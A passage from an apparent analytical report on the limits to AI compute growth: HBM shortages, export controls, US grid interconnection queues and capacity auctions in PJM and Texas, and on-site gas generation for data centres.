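Akimitsu argues that the main danger from concentrated inputs is losing them altogether, because a higher price barely changes the cost of the final product. This holds for a mineral such as gallium, which makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, but not for HBM, which accounts for about 63% of component spending. Akimitsu's formula multiplies an input's share of cost by its percentage price rise to get the percentage rise in cost. A 10% increase in HBM prices would therefore raise the component cost of an average accelerator by about 6.3%.

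### Sold-out periods and the risk of a glut

SK Hynix now predicts the longest shortage, saying in its third-quarter results that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 because advanced processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build (SK hynix, 2026). Its operating margin that quarter was 80%. Its DRAM prices rose by a high-20s percentage, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), while its revenue rose 32% from the previous quarter, so higher prices account for most of that growth. The price increase covers all of the company's DRAM and may not match the change in HBM prices, which SK Hynix negotiates separately.

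SK hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars to* (2026). That claim counts demand still under discussion as well as signed contracts. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, require deposits, and let prices move with the market within an agreed range. The deposits make these agreements good evidence that customers expect to need the memory, but the deals for the remaining "sold-out" capacity could still fall through.

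Nvidia also complained about memory supply in August, according to Money Today's *Nvidia also screams over memory shortage… Samsung and Hynix's supercycle extends further* (2026), which carried a forecast that the shortage would last through 2028. Samsung forecast in October that its third-quarter operating profit would rise more than 780% from a year earlier, which is consistent with scarcity but can't show how long it will last.

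Suppliers benefit from predicting shortages, because customers who expect to run short will sign longer contracts and accept higher prices, and investors will value the supplier more highly. SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day of its October results. Its forecast has also changed quickly. In 2025 it expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In August 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the company expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, but that nobody knew exactly how long it would last, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026).

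Buyers can also exaggerate how much they need. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent, rather than an order, with SK Hynix for more than twice the world's HBM production capacity at the time, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). SK Hynix now says customers are requesting more than twice what it can supply, but some may be asking for more than they need in case they receive only part of what they request.

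Whether the shortage ends in a glut will depend largely on how much of this demand is real. Memory has a long history of booms and busts, because makers expand when prices are high and the new factories can all open after demand has slowed. Suppose suppliers increase output by 40% a year for two years, matching the growth SK Hynix forecasts for the AI data centre market, but demand grows by only 20% a year. Supply would reach 1.96 times its present level. If buyers really want twice the present supply now, demand would reach 2.88 times the present supply, and the shortage would continue. If they want only 20% more than the present supply now, demand would reach 1.73 times the present supply, and about 12% of output would have no buyer.

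Kwak expects any future glut to be milder than past ones because suppliers increasingly customise AI memory for particular customers. Customisation discourages suppliers from producing memory without an order, but it also makes unwanted stock harder to sell to someone else, so it doesn't protect a supplier whose customer cuts back.

SK Hynix is preparing for that possibility. It plans to build the shells of new factories early, then open their clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) in stages and install equipment according to demand. It is also returning about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026. If it were certain of a shortage through 2030, it might have spent more of that money on factories, although it may already be building as fast as it can. TSMC likewise kept its capital budget at $60–64 billion in October while raising its forecast for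 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

The biggest risk to suppliers is that a few customers cut spending at the same time. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, acknowledged in October that large companies were looking more closely at the returns on their investments. The market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed down. Hsiao (2026) writes in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that the industry has moved from boom and bust to long-term contracts "for now".

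Chip orders could also fall if customers lacked the power to run the chips they had bought. TSMC has sent teams to check construction progress and power supply at American data centres, and Wei said in October that the feedback was good. TSMC has a strong reason to get this right, since it would be left with expensive idle factories if orders fell. Its management had already said in January that the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's wafer supply, not its customers' power, according to a machine-translated summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

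The shortage will probably last through 2027. SK Hynix has already settled its HBM volumes and prices for that year, and several of TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories won't reach volume production until the second half of 2027 or 2028. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain because it depends on AI spending that customers have not yet committed to.

### China: plentiful power, restricted chips

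American export controls add to the chip shortage in China. The country was a major buyer of HBM until the controls largely closed that market at the end of 2024. That December, Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. The controls also affect finished accelerators. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 GPUs in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably intended to sell to Chinese customers once exports were approved. At the H100's power rating, those chips would fill a site of about one gigawatt. They are an exception to Nieboer's observation that no GPUs are sitting in warehouses, though they were unsold because of missing export approval rather than a lack of electricity.

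Chinese companies still have other ways to get computing hardware. South Korean media reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, in some cases through 2035. They can also rent accelerators in other countries, where the rules allow it. Chinese developers have continued to release models despite the shortage. Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese models among the 164 frontier models released in 2025, compared with 68 American ones. This count doesn't include how much compute each model used, so it can't measure the effect of the controls.

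China can also withhold something the US chip industry needs. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. But the ban does not relieve China's shortage of HBM.

The claim that China can add electricity more easily is plausible but harder to check. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where annual generation rose only about 11% between 2020 and 2025, to 4,430 terawatt-hours. National totals don't show how long a Chinese data centre waits for a connection, or whether the spare power is near where developers want to build.

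Extra power can make up for older, less efficient chips, but only if there are enough of those chips. By the earlier conversion, matching the computing speed of a one-gigawatt site with 399,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about a million H100s and about 1.5 gigawatts of power. A country with plenty of electricity might find the extra half-gigawatt fairly easily, but it would also need about 600,000 more accelerators, each with its own HBM and packaging.

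## Why connecting a data centre to the grid takes years

A data centre can't run until its substation has power. The grid may have too few power stations to meet peak demand, or too few lines and transformers to carry their output to the site. Either shortage can delay a new gigawatt-scale data centre, even in a region that generates plenty of electricity over the year.

### Energy over a year and power at the peak

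Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce it almost exactly when customers use it. Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, therefore plan for the hour of highest demand, typically on a very hot afternoon or very cold morning.

A grid can have no capacity to spare at its peak even if much of its possible output goes unused over the year. In an invented example, a grid's power stations can reliably supply 100 gigawatts, and its customers draw 55 gigawatts on average and 87 at the peak. Over a year, customers use 482 of the 876 terawatt-hours the power stations could generate. But the operator also needs a reserve in case power stations break down. If that reserve is 15% above the peak, the grid needs all 100 gigawatts to serve its existing customers.

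A one-gigawatt data centre running day and night would add less than 2% to the energy this grid supplies in a year. It would also raise peak demand to 88 gigawatts and the supply required to about 101 gigawatts. The operator would then be short of supply for a few hours a year, and could refuse to connect the data centre for that reason alone.

Local power lines also limit how much electricity a data centre can get, however many power stations the region has. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 megawatts, feed one substation. Because either line could fail, the substation can safely supply only 600 megawatts. If its existing customers use 400 megawatts at peak demand, 200 are left for a data centre.

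### From application to switching on

Two American grid operators handle much of the demand from data centres. PJM serves 67 million people in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM's transmission and wholesale markets, while Texas regulators oversee most of what ERCOT does.

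A developer first applies to the local utility, stating the project's location, its maximum load and the date it should receive power. Large projects then go through a special process. The threshold is 75 megawatts in Texas, and PJM has proposed 50. Before ERCOT studies a project, Texas requires the developer to show that it controls the site and to commit money.

Engineers next add the data centre to a computer model of the grid and simulate peak hours in which a line or power station has failed. They look for overloaded equipment, low voltage and instability. A newer problem is that many data centres can switch to backup power at once after a brief voltage dip, suddenly leaving the grid with too much generation. In November PJM proposed "ride-through" rules for how large computing loads behave during such disturbances, citing an incident on 22 July.

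Study results can go out of date when another project withdraws, because that project may have been the reason for a planned line or may have used capacity that is now free. ERCOT is therefore starting to study projects in batches instead of one at a time, beginning with Batch Zero.

If the study finds a problem, the utility designs upgrades and signs a contract with the developer that sets out who pays. It then orders transformers and circuit breakers, gets permits and builds any new lines. Construction can take much longer than the study. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Engineers then test the connection, and the operator approves switching on the supply. Many sites increase their power use in steps as they install chips.

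The studies alone can take one to two years. On 16 November PJM asked FERC to approve a 12-month study that would be "twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), which implies that the current process takes about two years. PJM wouldn't accept the first applications under the new process until late November 2027, so the first results would come around the end of 2028. In Texas, developers had to submit their data for Batch Zero by July 2026, and ERCOT expected to finish the transmission plan in autumn 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). That schedule predates the pause Texas imposed in August.

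A project that gets its PJM study at the end of 2028 and then needs a new transmission line might wait until 2032 or later for full power. A project beside a substation with spare capacity could connect much sooner, so developers pay far more for land that already has power.

### Texas and its 474 gigawatts of requests

By late July 2026, developers had asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts of large loads, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand ERCOT has ever met is 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

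Most of these projects will probably never be built. A developer that plans to build a single one-gigawatt site but applies in five places adds five gigawatts to the queue. Other applicants have no tenant and hope to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. It doesn't cover requests in other states, so a company considering both Texas and Ohio can still appear in two queues.

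Deposits like the one for Batch Zero discourage weak applications. Under Texas's draft rules, a developer that withdraws would lose most of its deposit, but National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports strong opposition and says regulators may allow larger refunds.

In September ERCOT sorted projects into three provisional groups. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the totals, and ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains the first two.

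| Group | Projects | Gigawatts | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 | Many keep the capacity that earlier studies allotted them |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | Batch Zero will determine their capacity |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 | No place in Batch Zero |

These groups total 735 projects and 496.5 gigawatts, whereas the August queue reportedly had more than 1,800 projects and 474 gigawatts. The two counts evidently cover different lists, so neither is a breakdown of the other. Only 13% of the sorted capacity reached the top group.

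Even that group's 66.4 gigawatts may be too high a forecast. It is more than twice the roughly 30 gigawatts that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would draw at full load. Some of the projects aren't for AI, and the rest would fill up over several years, but filling them would take chips that are already scarce.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and said projects that failed to comply must not connect. The audit covers ownership, tax breaks, water, power and effects on neighbours. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero and its approvals to energise data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits that data centres had requested.

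Only the second pause has clearly ended. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, including one to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause on connections, although some coverage reported that the whole freeze had ended. Some paperwork has continued. Regulators approved a revised schedule on 20 August, and projects that ERCOT provisionally classed as base load can enter its stability assessments while they wait.

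By early December ERCOT had audit answers from 95% of the projects and planned to finish the audit by 10 December, a week before presenting the findings to state regulators. The public may learn little about individual projects. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had been open to it.

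Developers may then face another halt, because Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor in January, has promised a moratorium on data centres until lawmakers write stricter rules. A moratorium would be much worse for developers than a slow audit, because nobody could say when it would end. The uncertainty already favours sites that don't need ERCOT, including ones that generate all their own power.

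### How a capacity auction prices the peak

PJM has a shortage of power stations as well as slow connections. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 of those. To make sure it can meet the peak, PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available in a future year. These payments are separate from what the stations' owners earn for the electricity they generate.

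PJM first forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve. Owners of power stations and customers willing to cut their use then offer capacity at a price. PJM counts only the output it can expect from each source when the grid is most at risk, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. It accepts the cheapest offers first, until it has as much capacity as it wants to buy at the price it has reached. Every accepted seller in an area receives the same price.

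PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, didn't attract enough offers to supply capacity. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum FERC allowed (PJM, 2026). Even counting utilities that supply their own capacity, it was 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs to keep power shortages to no more than one in ten years. PJM will have smaller reserves and more risk, though it doesn't regard blackouts as inevitable. The previous auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short, the first time a PJM auction had done so for the whole region.

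At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs $118,625 a year, and the whole purchase comes to $16.4 billion. This cost matters a great deal to households but very little to an AI company. Capacity for a 300-megawatt data centre would cost about $36 million a year. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX about $11 billion a year for chips that would draw roughly that much power. The capacity charge would be about 0.3% of the rent, so a price several times higher would do little to discourage such a customer.

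High prices haven't yet brought many new power stations either. New plants and improvements to existing ones added only 525 megawatts in July, less than half of what the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana would draw at full load. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the system fails to bring new capacity online or encourage customers to cut demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The price cap may be partly to blame, because it limits what a new plant can earn. The auction also took place less than two years before the capacity was due, too late to build most large power stations in time. PJM plans to return to holding auctions three years ahead, and the next is due in December.

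PJM also wants to hold a one-time auction offering new suppliers contracts of up to 15 years. The average price could reach $555 per megawatt per day, and the plants would have to be running by the year that starts in June 2032. FERC accepted much of the design on 29 September but suspended the plan until 28 February 2027, mainly because it wasn't satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

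### The federal orders of 18 June

In October 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for connecting large loads, such as data centres, to the grid faster. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered each of the six grid operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, rather than issuing the single national rule that lawyers had expected.

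The orders covered five subjects: how operators study applications, how they keep upgrade costs off other customers' bills, how they treat data centres beside power stations, what service they offer customers who can cut their use, and how they study power stations built to serve nearby data centres. POWER's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load* reports that FERC said the operators' rules appeared "unjust and unreasonable". FERC needs that legal finding before it can replace the rules, and the orders themselves did not change any.

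All six operators have now proposed changes. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals. The table gives a main part of each.

| Grid operator | Proposal |
|---|---|
| PJM | One 12-month study for loads and power stations; new services for customers who limit their use |
| SPP (central states) | A limit on the upgrade costs that other customers share |
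| MISO (Midwest and South) | Standard cost-recovery contracts and a public dashboard |
| NYISO (New York) | A choice of guaranteed service, interruptible service or no withdrawals from the grid |
| CAISO (California) | A flexible connection to use while waiting for a full one |
| ISO-NE (New England) | New power supply from any customer who wants guaranteed service |

FERC still has to rule on these proposals. PJM wants several of its changes to take effect on 16 March 2027, but its faster study would start later, after PJM has worked through more of the applications in its current process. The orders have led to detailed plans within six months, which is quick for electricity regulation, but they are unlikely to shorten many waits before 2028 and can't make transformer manufacturing faster.

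### Who pays

Connecting a data centre creates three kinds of cost. The first is the equipment that links the site to the grid, which developers usually pay for. The second is upgrades deeper in the network, which may also help other customers. The third is the higher price that everyone pays for capacity when demand grows faster than supply.

Several AI companies, including Microsoft and Anthropic, promised in early 2026 to pay for grid upgrades and keep their data centres from raising other customers' bills. Consumer advocates object that these promises are voluntary. A company could also change its plans after a utility has built a line for it, leaving other customers to pay for equipment that may last 40 years.

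Contracts deal with that risk better than pledges do. Texas's draft standard contract would make the data centre pay for its connection, plus a minimum bill based on the peak demand it had reserved. New England's grid operator proposes an exit fee. SPP would let other customers share the cost of network upgrades only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The limit is $25 million for any site above 50 megawatts, so the owner of a one-gigawatt site that needed $300 million of upgrades would have to pay $275 million.

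Capacity prices are harder to deal with because one large customer can raise the price for everybody. Suppose a new one-gigawatt data centre raised PJM's auction price by $10 per megawatt per day while the price was below the cap. The other customers would pay about $500 million more a year, several times the data centre's own capacity bill. They would owe this extra amount even if the data centre paid its own bill in full. In practice the increase would be smaller, since some customers have fixed-price supply contracts.

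PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The auctions just before those four cost between $2.2 billion and $3.9 billion each (mestes, *PJM Once Again Failed to Acquire the Capacity It Says It Needs*). Part of the increase has other causes, but the monitor's estimate is large enough to make the consumer advocates' concern reasonable.

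No single regulator controls what each customer pays. FERC controls wholesale prices and transmission charges, while states decide how utilities divide those costs among homes, shops and data centres. PJM acknowledges that its special auction will protect households only if states act too (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM would charge each local area according to its expected growth in demand, but FERC objected that this measure would miss large data centres already included in the starting forecast. An area that had planned for data centres early could then pay too little.

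### Connecting sooner by using less at the peak

A data centre could shorten its wait by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short of it. In the invented grid above, a new one-gigawatt site would cause a shortage only when demand from other customers was within a gigawatt of its 87-gigawatt peak. If the site could stop drawing power from the grid in those hours, the grid could supply it for the rest of the year without another power station. The operator might pause a training run, send users' requests to another region, or switch to batteries and generators.

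*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known estimate of how much demand American grids could accept this way. They examined 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand, and calculated how much constant new load each could add if that load were cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed past peaks. The grids could take 76 gigawatts if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy use, 98 gigawatts if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%.

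A 0.5% cut over a year is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours. If a site's revenue falls in proportion to its running time, waiting a year for a full connection loses 200 times as much revenue as a year of these cuts. On those terms, almost any developer with chips ready should accept a flexible connection.

The estimate is generous. It leaves out the limits of local lines, so a region could have room for ten gigawatts and still be unable to deliver one to a particular substation. It also assumes that grids can keep meeting their past peaks, but old power stations close and PJM already expects to fall short of its reserve target. Data centres may also find it harder to cut their power use than the yearly average suggests, because the cuts tend to cluster in heatwaves or cold spells, when data centres in neighbouring regions may have to cut back too.

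The terms that grid operators offer or propose show how much flexibility they want from customers. Customers on PJM's proposed services would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of being told to. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. Texas's new process lets customers connect if ERCOT may cut their use when local lines are overloaded, a problem the Duke estimate leaves out. SPP proposes a service for sites that need no network upgrades, but it would cut their use to zero whenever the local price of electricity passed $25 per megawatt-hour. Holland & Knight says that is well below the price triggers other operators propose, so these customers could be cut off for far more than 44 hours a year.

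Grid operators have less freedom to impose cuts on customers who haven't agreed to them. PJM wanted large new users to bring extra power supplies or risk losing power first in an emergency. FERC rejected that part of the plan in the autumn because states decide which customers lose power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and he asked states to write rules requiring this.

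## Generating power on site, and plans for data centres in orbit

A data centre that can't get a full grid connection can generate its own electricity. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Some sites have no grid connection. Others run on generators until the utility connects them, then keep the generators as backup. Others combine a large on-site plant with a small grid connection. For example, a 1,000-megawatt data centre that is allowed to draw only 250 megawatts from the grid has to generate the other 750 itself.

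Most of these plants burn natural gas. SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on chips and data centres, counts firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site power equipment at AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Very little of it is running yet. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that such plants will power about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. One of the largest, built for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. They can produce over 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, which leaves enough to run the cooling and to cover for engines that are out of service.

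### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, while industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for use on the ground. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which raises its efficiency above 60% but makes it slow to build. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like car engines, and fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

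The cost of their electricity depends mainly on the price of the machine and the fuel it burns:

cost per MWh = yearly capital charge per MW ÷ hours run per year + gas price ÷ efficiency

The estimates below assume a yearly capital charge of 15% of the purchase price (roughly a ten-year loan at 8% interest), 8,000 hours a year at full output, and gas at $4 per million British thermal units, or $13.65 per megawatt-hour of heat. On these assumptions, an aeroderivative turbine bought for $1.85 million per megawatt costs about $35 in capital per megawatt-hour of electricity and, at 38% efficiency, another $36 in fuel.

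Most of the prices and delivery times come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The fuel-cell price of $3.5 million per megawatt is an assumption, as are the efficiencies of 35% for industrial turbines, 43% for engines, 55% for fuel cells and 60% for combined-cycle plants. The combined-cycle price is the $2.4 million that Nieboer expects for large turbines by 2027.

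| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Installation | Rough cost per MWh | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $71 | Waste fuel when not at full, steady output |
| Industrial turbines | 12–36 months | Weeks for small units | $70 | Low efficiency and a slower start |
| Reciprocating engines | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones | $66 | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
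| Fuel cells | Shorter than for turbines | A few weeks | $90 | Unproven at gigawatt scale |
| Combined-cycle plants | 3–4 years | About 2 years | $68 | Too slow for most AI projects |

The differences of a few dollars mean little, because the efficiencies are approximate and the estimates leave out maintenance, which can be a large job. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a two-gigawatt site with 500 small engines, each needing minor service every 2,000 hours, would need more than 2,000 services a year, or about six a day.

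The table also leaves out spare machines, batteries and electrical equipment. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant with everything included would cost about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Its electricity would cost a little over $100 per megawatt-hour, assuming the same financing terms and that cooling adds 20% to the load.

Most off-grid sites need batteries because AI training makes power demand rise and fall rapidly. Thousands of GPUs do heavy calculations at the same moment and then pause together to exchange data. At Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb them. A sudden drop in load can also push a turbine below about half of its rated output, where its emissions rise sharply.

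These problems are less noticeable on the public grid because thousands of heavy spinning generators keep it steady. These generators also deliver a surge of current during a short circuit, which circuit breakers use to detect the fault. Engines and turbines on a private site can supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs. A site that relies on those three sources needs extra equipment to make its breakers work.

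Solar panels and batteries can run a small data centre. Crusoe, a data centre developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have operated one in Nevada since June 2025, using used car batteries and 12 megawatts of solar panels, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. That rate would mean 70 hours without power a year, compared with about six hours on the American grid, which averages 99.93%. Some AI companies now accept even lower availability. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for 99%. Lower targets make on-site power cheaper because the owner buys fewer spare generators.

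### Turbine makers are selling slots for 2032

The delivery times in the table date from late 2025, and waits for new turbines have grown since. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues were reporting that manufacturers had no free production slots until after 2030. In October, GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, expected to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast at least 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027. That would effectively sell out the company through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). New contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of 2025.

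Data centres will get only part of this equipment, because utilities are buying the same turbines. Some of the 150 gigawatts may never reach a customer. Only about 90 gigawatts would be firm orders, and most of the rest would be reservations for later production. SemiAnalysis has also found buyers without a site who paid deposits in the hope of reselling their place in the queue. The most visible resale so far was at 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. This speculation makes final demand look larger than it is, as multiple applications do in the grid queues, although a high resale price shows that somebody wants the turbine soon.

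Production is growing slowly. GE Vernova plans to make 30 gigawatts of gas equipment a year by 2030, and even at that rate 150 gigawatts would take five years. The blades are the hardest parts to make, as they have to withstand extreme heat and contain special nickel alloys. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started making turbine blades itself.

Engine makers can expand more easily because their machines run cooler and are made from more ordinary metals. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at OpenAI's Texas site, plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Utilities buy few of these engines, so AI companies face less competition for them. SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

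### Why AI companies will pay more for electricity

A site drawing one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $876 million at $100 per megawatt-hour, which is roughly the price of off-grid power.

The chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. In late 2025 a company renting out a gigawatt of AI computing could earn $10–12 billion a year, according to Pandey and colleagues. That rent covers the chips, the building and the electricity. At the $11 billion midpoint, electricity is about 4% of the rent if it costs $50 per megawatt-hour and 8% if it costs $100. Recent rents are much higher. Google's rent of $920 million a month for about 300 megawatts at SpaceX is equivalent to roughly $37 billion per gigawatt per year. At the same electricity prices, electricity would be between 1% and 2.5% of that rent.

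Electricity is a larger share of the owner's spending than of the rent, because the rent includes the owner's profit. The building and its on-site power plant commonly cost more than $20 billion per gigawatt, or about $3 billion a year at the 15% capital charge used above. Even so, doubling the electricity price from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour would add only $438 million a year to the costs of a one-gigawatt data centre, which takes in at least $10 billion a year.

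Opening a site earlier is worth much more than saving on electricity. Opening a 400-megawatt site six months early brings in about $2.2 billion at the 2025 rent. Paying $100 per megawatt-hour for its electricity instead of $50 costs an extra $175 million a year, so the early revenue would cover the difference for more than twelve years.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a developer selling access to its own model can earn $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. This is a best case, because it assumes that the whole gigawatt serves paying customers, and developers use much of their compute for research. At the 2025 rent, paying off the same plant would take five and a half months of revenue, which is still much shorter than the wait of several years for a grid connection.

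### What more money can't speed up

Being willing to pay for power doesn't guarantee getting it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, as arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes nearly the opposite view. It says that data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power and that hyperscalers can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own. The second claim fits poorly with the evidence from 2026 that the chip shortage is more widespread than the electricity shortage. The figures above support CSIS's further claim that developers care far more about how soon they get power than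 about its price.

In a SemiAnalysis forecast, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add about 15 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity a year for all customers, while data centres alone add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026. They calculate that the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027. Yet they forecast even faster data centre growth afterwards, with on-site plants powering more than half of new sites from 2028. Their forecast is therefore compatible with Epoch's optimism, provided suppliers can deliver tens of gigawatts of equipment a year to an industry that will have about 3 gigawatts running by the end of 2026.

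A company that pays 46% extra for an earlier turbine gets power sooner, but the factory makes no more turbines that year. Manufacturers do expand in response to higher prices, but that takes years. Strazik says a newly installed machine in a GE Vernova factory typically needs six to twelve months to reach its planned output.

Generators also need transformers and switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for the transformers that connect power plants at three to four years, up from about 18 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) gives a wait of four to five years for transformers in general. Skilled workers can be just as hard to find. The United States has only about 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts of combined-cycle plants.

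Air permits depend on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full capacity all year. Above 250 tons of any one pollutant, a simple gas plant needs a full federal review, which can add years. The limit is lower in areas where the air is already polluted. In Dallas and Houston, it is 25 tons for nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs. A well-controlled plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons at about 259 megawatts, so a gigawatt-scale site would far exceed that limit unless it used cleaner technology.

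Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how permit and pipeline problems can delay on-site generation. In November 2025 its developers applied for two gas plants and proposed to cap one at 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides, 1.1 tons below the federal limit. State officials said they couldn't practically enforce a cap so close to the limit, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. The developers withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%, but the state's supreme court still halted the new permit proceedings in August. The gas pipeline was also due in August, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Oracle can easily afford to pay more for power, but that won't resolve either delay.

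### Colossus and the turbines across the state line

xAI was the company that persuaded the industry to try on-site gas. It opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in July 2024 using rented turbines and engines on trucks. The 150-megawatt substation that connected the site to the grid began delivering power only in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin as data centers rush to turn on*, so the generators gained xAI about four months.

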